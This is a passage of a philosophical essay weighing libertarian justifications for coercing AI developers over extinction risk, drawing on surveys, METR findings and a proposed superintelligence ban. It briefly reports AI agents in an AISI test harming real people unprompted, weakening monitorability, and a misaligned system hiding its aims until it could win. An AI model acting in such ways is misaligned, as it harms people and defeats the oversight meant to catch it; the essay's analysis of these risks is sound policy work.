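Even if officials may stop some developers to defend others, a ban on dangerous AI would also restrict many people who threaten nobody. The table uses Nozick's test, which permits force against a sufficiently risky act once the harm can happen without another wrong decision. Rothbard and Warren would allow less force.

| Group | Does defence justify force against them? | What would still need an exception? |
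|---|---|---|
| Reckless developers | Yes, once they start a dangerous system or plan to | Stopping earlier research that isn't part of such a plan |
| Careful developers | Only if their system is still dangerous | Stopping systems that they can show to be safe |
| Chip owners | Only for chips that a dangerous system is using | Seizing or restricting all other chips |
| Ordinary users | No | Stopping them from running harmless software that they already have |
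| Taxpayers | No | Making them pay, unless the state may already tax them for defence |

*Reckless developers* are the easiest case. If a company knows that its system might kill everyone and starts it without serious precautions, it resembles the man with the revolver. The company's hope of surviving and making money makes no difference, since the man may also hope that the chamber is empty.

*Careful developers* are harder to classify, because care reduces blame but may not remove the danger. If a system still has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone after its developer has taken every reasonable precaution, the risk is twice that of Nozick's roulette wheel. Officials may stop the developer even though he deserves no punishment.

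Now suppose ten developers each plan to start a system, and one of the ten is deadly, but nobody can tell which. As far as anyone knows, each system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, so Nozick's test would let officials stop all ten. If one developer then proves that his system is safe, he no longer imposes that risk. Banning him anyway, perhaps because a blanket ban is easier to enforce, would require an exception.

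Most chip owners threaten nobody, because a chip does no harm until someone decides to misuse it. But defence against a threat can sometimes justify damaging an innocent person's property. If a man attacks you with a rifle he hired from a shop, you may break the rifle, although the shopkeeper has done nothing wrong. Officials could likewise disable chips that a dangerous system is running on, even if the developer only rents them. This argument wouldn't justify seizing chips that a film studio uses for animation. Limiting everyone's chip purchases would also need an exception, since most buyers have no dangerous plans.

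*Ordinary users* lose something when officials close a developer's laboratory, but not necessarily anything they had a right to. If the police close a restaurant that poisons its neighbours, they don't infringe the rights of its customers, who can at most ask the owner for their money back. But officials would need an exception to search a user's computer and delete a harmless program he already owned, because he threatens nobody by using it to write letters.

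A right to stop one person isn't a right to coerce another, and taxation is the clearest case. You may shoot a man who is trying to kill you, but it doesn't follow that you may take a stranger's gun to do it. Sasha Volokh would allow taxes to pay for stopping developers who were violating rights. An anarchist like Rothbard, who regards all taxation as theft, would have to fund inspectors with voluntary contributions or accept a catastrophe exception, even if every developer the inspectors stopped was an aggressor.

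## Is AI risk grave and likely enough to count?

Most chip owners, users and taxpayers threaten nobody, so officials need a catastrophe exception to justify coercing them in order to reduce existential AI risk. Whether AI risk qualifies depends on how much people could lose, how likely the loss is, how soon officials would have to act, and how far coercion would lower the risk.

Extinction passes any reasonable threshold of size, because it would kill about eight billion people. Many estimates of AI risk also cover outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. If living that way were a tenth as bad for each person as dying, the total loss would equal 800 million deaths. Nozick would have a particular reason to call such a loss of control a moral horror, since he thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan. The dispute is therefore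 about the other three tests.

### How probable is extinction?

People still cite surveys from 2023, although AI has changed so much since then that they are out of date. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that year. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

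If the threshold is 10 percent, the median is below it and the mean is above it, so officials have to decide which to use. If nine people say 1 percent and one says 99 percent, the mean is 10.8 percent, which is above the threshold even though nine of the ten estimates are far below it. Officials who must show that the danger is too great on most reasonable estimates should therefore use the median, so the 2023 answers don't meet the threshold.

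The wording of the question also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another 2023 result, that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. But respondents were asked to assume that someone develops AI that outperforms humans on all tasks. A researcher who gave that only an even chance would put the overall risk at half her answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question.

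The choice of respondents can make an even larger difference. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of Grace's question, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so their estimate is weak evidence of what experts think.

Other surveys cover researchers' preferences and worries rather than their probability estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3 percent named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11 percent named malicious use. These results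 are compatible with each other and with the 5 percent median, because someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

Forecasting tournaments recruit people who have predicted other events well. The 0.38 percent estimate that one critic used to price apocalypse insurance came from a 2022 tournament, so it is also dated.

Individual researchers disagree much more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven well-known people's estimates, from less than 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Ten of the eleven give figures of 10 percent or more, but they aren't a representative sample, since people known for worrying about AI are more likely to publish a number. The figures are also uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on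 neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50 percent for him. The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, either. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent as the chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which most people might survive.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), was more specific in September 2026. After a colleague resigned over the danger, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and said of the chance, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). The State of AI reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he judged current models to be low-risk, according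 to the 15 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, so his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet. It might support limits on training new models, but it gives officials no reason to delete the ones people already use.

Others have given similar warnings. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) gives no percentage for this risk.

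These estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's is for ten years, the tournament's runs to 2100, and Grace's question had no end date. A 10 percent risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1.4 percent per decade. If lawmakers apply the gate to ten years at a time, Hubinger's estimate passes, but a 10 percent risk spread evenly to 2100 does not.

### How much are the estimates worth?

Shendruk objects that such numbers sound scientific but aren't based on data. She is right that they aren't frequencies, since each estimate is a judgement about how AI will develop and how people will respond. The highest figure on the 2025 list is about 10,000 times the lowest, and experts would be unlikely to disagree this much if they could measure the risk.

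Critics also charge that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this charge but takes the warnings seriously, because dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly alarmed in private. The charge is a good reason not to rely on employees alone, but it doesn't explain why Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, is worried too.

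Experts have also misjudged shorter-term questions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by 15 to 30 percent this year, well below the latest measurement. This error made AI look less urgent than it was, but experts who can misjudge a single year could also make AI look too urgent when they forecast a decade ahead.

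None of this shows that the risk is small. Experts who know too little to put it at 10 percent also know too little to put it at 0.1 percent. Their ignorance still helps the owner of a laboratory under the gate rule, because officials have to prove that the risk exceeds one in ten. It helps him less under the discounting rule, which can permit closure when the risk is as low as one in 8,000. Only LeCun's estimate is below that level. If he is right, even a measure that removed the whole risk would save fewer than 800,000 lives in expectation, and officials could not close the laboratory under either rule.

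### How soon would officials have to act?

An exception can apply even if the catastrophe is not imminent, but officials should wait for better evidence if they will still be able to prevent the catastrophe later. How long they can wait depends partly on how fast AI is improving.

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the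 next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

Suppose that, at the old pace, a system capable of killing everyone is six years away, and that a ban takes two years to negotiate and enforce. Officials could then study the evidence for four years before acting. If progress is twice as fast, the system arrives in three years and they can wait only one year. At 1.4 times the old pace, they can wait a little over two years.

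Nobody knows whether six years is the right starting point. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that no laboratory had announced a working version. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so officials might not notice their last chance to act.

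Officials would also struggle to prove their case in public with METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A laboratory owner could object that he can't answer evidence he hasn't seen. A court could examine it in private, as courts sometimes do with military secrets, but the owner would then have to trust the judges.

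AI can progress rapidly without posing a high risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on models it expects to build rather than on current ones.

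Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about what to do next. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a different warning sign, which is that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected, and that alignment remains unsolved.

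AISI's own tests have also gone wrong. It gave AI agents internet access for a hacking exercise, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them after tightening its controls, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

To see how such evidence affects estimates of extinction risk, suppose that AI will kill everyone only if people build a system capable of it, the system pursues a goal that is fatal to us, and nobody stops it in time. A pessimist who gives each step a 50 percent chance, given the earlier ones, puts the total risk at 12.5 percent. If AISI's findings persuade her that the chance of failing to stop the system is 70 percent, her total rises to 17.5 percent. For a sceptic who gives the fatal goal a 1 percent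 chance but otherwise agrees with her, the total rises from 0.25 to 0.35 percent.

Both have responded reasonably to the evidence, and they still disagree about whether the risk meets a 10 percent threshold. The hacking incident should make the sceptic less confident in his 1 percent estimate, since the agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for. But harming a few people online is very different from trying to kill everyone, which AISI doesn't say the agents wanted to do.

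### How much would coercion lower the risk?

The case for a measure depends on how much it reduces the risk, so even a very high risk of extinction doesn't justify closing a laboratory if the risk would be just as high afterwards. The table again uses assumed values of 8 billion lives at stake, a threshold of one million lives for closing a laboratory, and a gate of 10 percent. The 11 percent in the last two rows is an illustrative figure that fits Hubinger's "above 10 percent".

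| Chance of extinction if officials do nothing | Effect of the measure | Expected lives saved | Discounting rule | Gate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent (2022 tournament) | Removes 1 percent of the risk | 304,000 | No | No |
| 0.38 percent (2022 tournament) | Removes half of the risk | 15.2 million | Yes | No |
| 5 percent (median researcher in 2023) | Removes 1 percent of the risk | 4 million | Yes | No |
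| 11 percent (Hubinger in 2026) | Removes 1 percent of the risk | 8.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 11 percent (Hubinger in 2026) | Removes none of the risk | None | No | No |

Under the discounting rule, AI risk is likely enough to count on almost any published estimate, provided the measure works. A more serious measure has to achieve more. If the threshold is 5 million lives, a one-year ban on 100,000 engineers would fail on the figures in the third row of the table and pass on those in the fourth.

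Under the gate rule, the answer depends on whose estimates officials believe. The broad survey's estimate is below 10 percent, but the survey is three years old and predates the acceleration METR measured. The recent estimates that pass the gate come from a few people who volunteered them. A court that wanted the judgement of most experts should ask for a new survey with a representative sample, a stated period and a question about extinction alone. Until then, officials won't have proved that the danger passes the gate, but they have good reason to investigate it urgently.

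It is also uncertain whether coercion would remove much of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* supports a halt but says it would have to include all relevant companies and governments. If one country closed its laboratories and the engineers and investors moved abroad, the effect might be close to that in the last row. The closures could even raise the risk if they allowed a less careful developer to take the lead. An increase from 11 to 12 percent would mean 80 million more deaths in expectation, and neither rule could justify closures that had this effect.

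An agreement that broad would be hard to reach. One expert told CNA for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that it could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. Only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

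In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately set the pace of AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Their statement is evidence that voluntary restraint may not be enough, but also that officials can't yet enforce a reliable halt. Developing the tools would be a sensible first step, because it would make later coercion more effective without forcing anyone to stop work now.

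Some proposals aim to delay superintelligence instead of preventing it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to postpone it to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The delay could remove much of the danger if researchers learn to control such systems in the meantime. If they learn nothing, people gain some years of life but face the same risk later. Officials who defend a delay therefore have to say what they expect researchers to achieve during it.

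### Lives lost to delay

A ban could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the polling group AIPI summarises the argument by opponents of regulation that regulating AI too early would sacrifice its benefits and give China an advantage. Supporters reply that the same AI abilities that speed up drug discovery also make it easier to create biological weapons.

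Officials should subtract the lives lost by delaying AI from the lives they expect to save. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths. A measure that removes 1 percent of an 11 percent risk still passes, since it saves 8.8 million lives in expectation, or 2.8 million after the subtraction. With a 5 percent risk, the same measure saves 4 million lives in expectation, which is fewer than the 6 million lost to the delay.

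Delay matters less when a ban would remove much of the danger. Halving a 5 percent risk saves 200 million lives in expectation, far more than the 6 million lost to delay. Someone would have to be very optimistic about AI to reject that ban because of the delay. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, ten years without it would lose 300 million lives. Halving an 11 percent risk would still save more, at 440 million.

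A libertarian might give the patients more weight than this calculation does, because officials who enforce a ban use force to stop other people from developing a cure. That is more like holding back a lifeguard than like not attempting the rescue yourself. A dying patient could fairly ask whether a ban on systems that might kill everyone also has to cover the research that might save her.

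## What coercion would an exception permit?

The patient's question is about how far coercion may go. Suppose AI risk is grave and likely enough for a catastrophe exception. Officials may then infringe rights in order to avert the catastrophe, but rights keep their full force against acts that do nothing to avert it. Five conditions follow:

- *The measure must be necessary.* If officials could avert the danger without infringing anyone's rights, the danger gives them no reason to infringe any.
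- *It must be likely enough to work.* A measure that leaves the danger as it was infringes rights for nothing.
- *It must be the least serious infringement that suffices.* The catastrophe doesn't justify any harm beyond what it takes to avert it.
- *It must fall first on the people who create the danger.* They can usually end the danger by changing what they do, and some of them may be liable to defensive force anyway. Other people would bear a burden for something they don't control.
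- *It must end when the danger does.* After that, nothing justifies it.

Officials can test whether force is necessary by asking first. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to stop building machines that humans can't control. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he cited statements by each company that it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky, and he warned that the Senate would act if the companies didn't. One unsuccessful letter is weak evidence that only force will work. Many employees of these companies say that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, but the companies might be willing to slow down together. If competition law deters them from agreeing to this, Congress could exempt the agreement without infringing anyone's rights.

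Customers may also be cautious even when no law requires it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that organisations that predict criminal or insurance risks mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, and that safety is a major reason. Such caution makes some limits on the use of AI unnecessary. It offers less protection against a laboratory that runs a dangerous system on its own premises, where no customer has to approve it.

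The third condition is hard to apply because no measure will remove the whole risk, which makes it unclear what "suffices" means. The best answer is to compare each measure with the next milder one. Suppose licensing would lower the chance of extinction by 3.9 percentage points, and closing every laboratory would lower it by 4. Closure would save 320 million lives in expectation compared with doing nothing, but only 8 million compared with licensing. If the additional infringement is permissible only when it saves at least 10 million lives, officials may go no further than licensing.

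The last condition affects how lawmakers should write a measure. Sanders's bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress never passed such a law, the halt would continue even after the danger had passed. A better rule would have each measure expire on a fixed date unless officials prove again that it is necessary.

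Ending a ban can be dangerous too. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred consider a ban on deploying AI during which investors keep funding research. When the ban ends, companies might release very capable systems all at once, without the gradual testing that normal use provides. Officials may therefore have to lift some bans in stages, but they would have to show that each remaining stage still reduces the danger.

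### A ladder of measures

A sliding threshold gives a rough way to compare measures. In the earlier examples, a death counted as 10,000 points and the averted harm had to be 1,000 times as serious as the infringement, so a measure would have to save one life in expectation for every 10 points of infringement. The numbers of people and points in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | Whose rights it infringes | Points each | Expected lives it must save | Evidence of effect needed |
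|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 20 developers | 10 | 20 | Outsiders can recognise a danger from what developers tell them |
| Licensing | 20 developers | 100 | 200 | Tests can tell dangerous systems from safe ones |
| Mandatory insurance | 20 developers | 200 | 400 | Premiums rise with the real risk |
| Computing limits | 10,000 chip buyers | 50 | 50,000 | Dangerous systems need more chips than the limit allows |
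| One-year moratorium | 100,000 engineers | 500 | 5 million | The work doesn't move abroad, and researchers use the time |
| Five years in prison | 100 offenders | 5,000 | 50,000 | Fines and closures would not deter them |
| Seizure of hardware | 10,000 chip owners | 500 | 500,000 | Someone would soon use the chips for a dangerous system |
| General surveillance | 8 billion people | 10 | 8 billion | Watchers would notice a plot in time to stop it |

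Disclosure is easy to justify because, although it forces developers to reveal things they would rather keep secret, it only has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 400 million. It also produces the evidence officials need before they can justify anything harsher. The main worry is that a published report could help other developers build dangerous systems faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's findings. Officials can reduce this risk by having inspectors read the sensitive parts in private.

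Licensing is more serious because a developer needs permission before acting, and a refusal amounts to a ban on that developer alone. Governments can test systems without requiring a licence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. A licence adds something to testing only if officials would refuse it to systems that fail, and if the tests are good enough to justify that power.

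Insurance can't cover extinction, but it could cover smaller accidents. One of Huemer's readers suggests making sellers liable for what buyers do with dangerous products. If gun makers had to pay for shootings, he argues, they would immediately set up the best background checks ever. This would help against extinction only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophic ones. Sterri thinks they might, because developers learn from minor accidents how to avoid catastrophic ones. But Sterri also discusses a worry raised by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing small accidents could make the public complacent and a ban less likely.

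Most people affected by a computing limit have no dangerous plans, so the limit should be as high as safety allows. If it restricted only the 50 largest buyers instead of 10,000, it would have to save 250 lives in expectation rather than 50,000. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so officials would have to lower the limit over time, restricting more and more innocent buyers. Seizing chips is harder to justify than limiting purchases, because the owners have already paid for them. If officials could instead seal the chips until the danger had passed, the third condition would require them to do so.

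A moratorium on the work of 100,000 engineers has to lower the risk by one in 1,600. This is a modest requirement if AI risk is anywhere near 5 percent and the moratorium works. Prison is worse for each person than anything else in the table, but it affects few people, and they can avoid it by obeying the law, provided the law makes clear what it forbids.

On these numbers, general surveillance is mild for each person, about as bad as ten trespasses, but it affects everyone. It therefore meets the threshold only if it turns certain extinction into certain survival. A country that watched only its own 340 million residents would have to lower the risk by 4.25 percentage points to meet the threshold, and it would miss anyone plotting abroad.

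Some libertarians cannot use this argument, because they deny that losses to different people add up. If officials consider each person separately, saving one life is enough to justify imposing a 10-point loss on you by watching you, and the same is true for each of your neighbours. These libertarians can still object that surveillance fails the fourth condition, since nearly everyone it burdens threatens nobody.

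### Huemer's case for universal monitoring

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer argues that nothing short of surveillance may work in the end. He had defended anarchism in a book, and he calls this one of the few arguments against liberty that he finds hard to answer. It goes as follows:

1. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, time and expertise.
2. People can turn almost any powerful technology to harm. A device that lets an amateur design a cute, long-lived kitten could also let him design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS.
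3. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. Among 8 billion people, at least one will want to.
5. Bans on particular technologies may fail, because we can't foresee every way of destroying humanity.
6. Defences may fail for the same reason, and because attacking is usually cheaper than defending. Huemer recounts that when the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that America would simply build more missiles.
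7. So everyone may have to be under close watch at all times, so that others can step in when someone starts trying to destroy the world.

Huemer says the monitoring should apply especially to government officials. He doesn't endorse this solution, and he ends by asking readers for a better one.

Several readers replied that the state is an existential risk. One pointed out that small groups have used states to ruin whole peoples, and that nothing guarantees a state will handle existential risks better than a market. Huemer agrees that governments are dangerous but thinks individuals would be far more so. He is nearly certain that if every individual could destroy humanity, it would be gone within a year. If only the largest governments could, he thinks we would survive for a long time, since almost everyone wants to live and a large group is unlikely to choose to die.

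This is a good answer about deliberate destruction, but governments can also start wars that nobody expected to destroy humanity. A government that watched everyone could also make itself impossible to remove. Humanity might then survive but lose control of its future, which is one of the outcomes the monitoring was supposed to prevent. Monitoring the officials would help only if the monitors were outside their control.

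Other readers proposed milder measures. One suggested putting software in dangerous devices that would report misuse or shut the device down, so that officials could monitor machines instead of people. Huemer replied that people would learn to disable the software. They might, but they can also learn to avoid cameras and informers, so the same objection applies to his own proposal. Another reader suggested better moral education, and Huemer answered that cultures already teach people not to murder, which makes murder rare but not rare enough. If education left only one person in a billion who wanted to destroy the world, there would still be eight such people in a population of 8 billion.

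A reader who signed as Yujiri objected that Huemer ignores how much freedom is worth to the people he wants to save. Yujiri argued that if tyranny made life half as good for everyone, saving 100 trillion future lives would sacrifice the equivalent of 50 trillion. The objection is serious because monitoring that halved the value of every life would have to double humanity's chance of survival just to break even, which is possible only if that chance would otherwise be 50% or less.

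Another reader doubted that a technology would go from harmless to fatal overnight. They thought someone would probably use it for a lesser attack first, such as destroying the internet, and people could reconsider their freedoms then. This argument fits the condition of necessity, but it is less reassuring about AI. Sterri notes that a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to win, in which case we would get no warning.

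Even if Huemer is right about the distant future, his argument doesn't yet justify surveilling everyone to prevent an AI catastrophe. Building the most capable systems still takes many chips and skilled engineers, so officials can concentrate on a few companies. But the argument does give officials a reason to act early, because if restricting those companies now would keep world-ending tools from becoming widely available, it could spare billions of people from surveillance later. A libertarian should accept this reasoning only with evidence that the tools would spread, since otherwise officials could defend almost any restriction as a way to avoid a worse one.

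### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines several measures from the table. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe most of its provisions:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence. The definition covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
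- A ban on systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.
- An immediate pause on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules.
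- After the pause, a federal charter for every company that builds or sells advanced AI. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty", under which a company would lose its right to do business.

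Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

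The most damaging objection comes from the libertarian magazine Reason. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen notes that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed precursor characteristic, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their description, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use.

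Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. But its ban on precursors is separate from the pause, so a system small enough to escape the pause could still be illegal. For example, nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie, which seems to give it the capacity to deceive humans.

The ban on precursors therefore fails at least two of the conditions. A smaller infringement would suffice, because even Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, judges current models to be low-risk. The ban also reaches people who create no danger, such as someone who keeps a copy of a model to check her spelling, or perhaps a saver whose pension fund invests in a developer. The words "could lead to" set no minimum probability, so they impose neither the discounting rule's limit nor the gate rule's. The sponsors could fix much of this by setting measurable levels for each trait and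 exempting existing systems. Their summary already suggests a milder remedy, in which the new agency supervises the removal of a dangerous capability, such as resisting shutdown, without destroying the whole system.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is less troubling in itself, since most people would punish a man who recklessly risks your life by firing a revolver at you with one chamber loaded. But under the ban on precursors, someone could be punished for being reckless only about whether his software has a trait on the list, even if it endangers nobody. A sentence that suits an illegal bomb-maker would be far too harsh for that person.

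The pause is easier to defend because it applies to few companies and has a purpose that milder measures can't achieve. If AI research is accelerating as fast as METR estimates, a dangerous system might appear while officials are still writing the rules. But the number of operations measures a project's size, not its danger. More seriously, the pause ends when the department has enough staff and rules, regardless of the risk. A president could prolong it by leaving some posts vacant. A fixed expiry date, with renewal only on new evidence, would protect developers better.

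The permanent ban on superintelligence has the same fault in a stronger form. If researchers learned to control such systems, the ban would still apply. Congress could repeal it, but people shouldn't have to win a majority to get their rights back. The half of the definition that covers any system better than people at most tasks is also too broad, since such a system might not be dangerous.

It is also unclear how much a domestic ban would lower the risk. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. Casar defends mandatory rules by saying that companies in no other industry choose their own safety standards. This is a good reply to developers who prefer voluntary commitments, but it doesn't show that a ban would stop the work rather than move it to another country. The sponsors would need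 evidence that it would, and any use of force across borders would need a much stronger case.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans. A narrower ban would infringe fewer people's rights, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term once without defining it.

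### May private people use force?

Nozick holds that a state has only the rights its citizens could have given it. If he is right, an exception that lets officials close a laboratory must already permit some private person to close it. This may seem to imply that anyone who fears extinction may attack an AI company.

The exception wouldn't permit a private attack today, because the attack would have to meet the same five conditions and doesn't come close. In a country with elections, courts and a free press, people who fear AI can publish evidence, sue, resign, vote and campaign for new laws. As long as they can do these things, violence isn't necessary. Losing one vote doesn't change this, because the losers can try to persuade people again.

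An attack would also be very unlikely to work. Many people in many companies and countries know how to build advanced AI, so harming one company or its staff would leave the danger roughly unchanged. It could easily make things worse by making companies more secretive, leading governments to treat peaceful critics as suspects, and turning the public against AI safety. The expected number of lives saved would then be zero or less, so no threshold, however low, would permit the attack.

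Sterri raises a similar doubt about a much milder strategy, letting AI accidents happen so that the public will support a ban. Sterri questions whether it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for a goal that might never be achieved and might prove unnecessary. The doubt applies more strongly to attackers, because they would do the harm themselves.

Private judgement is also unreliable when many people act on it. Suppose a million people are worried about AI, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless laboratory is about to kill everyone. If each may act on his own conclusion, about 100 people will attack harmless laboratories. Yujiri similarly argued to Huemer that even if you could show that it would be right for you to seize power to save humanity, it wouldn't follow that you should let others do so, and that nearly everyone thinks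 his own intentions are good.

A public body can gather evidence, hear the owner's objections and apply one rule to every laboratory, so it can meet conditions that a lone attacker can't. A critic might reply that this gives the state a special privilege, but people can combine their abilities without creating new rights. Ten people may be able to lift a car off a child when none could do it alone, although each had the same permission to try. Anarchists who reject the state would need some other institution to meet those conditions, such as the neutral arbiter in the principles that Kinsella cites.

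The argument still allows private action in rare emergencies. Suppose a technician has clear evidence that an AI system is about to escape and kill people, and his employer refuses to act. If he has no time to call for help and can stop the system by cutting the power, he may do so. He infringes his employer's property rights, but he injures nobody and can explain himself to a court afterward.

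## What is owed to people whose rights are infringed?

A technician who cuts the power in an emergency may save many lives but wreck his employer's equipment. If he acted permissibly, does he have to pay for the damage? Philosophers usually approach this question through the case of a hiker caught in a blizzard. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg 1977), the hiker smashes a window of a locked cabin, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm.

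Feinberg thinks the hiker is justified in doing all of this. But he expects almost everyone to agree that the hiker must pay for the food, the window and the furniture, just as a borrower must repay a debt. Feinberg concludes that the owner's right was still in force. Otherwise the hiker might feel sorry for the owner, or give him something out of charity, but wouldn't owe him compensation.

### Does the debt show that the right survived?

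Thomson makes a similar argument in *Some Ruminations on Rights*. A child will soon die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and nobody can ask you. Thomson thinks we may break open the box but must later offer to pay at least part of what this cost you. She argues that it would be hard to explain why we must pay if you had no right that we leave the box alone.

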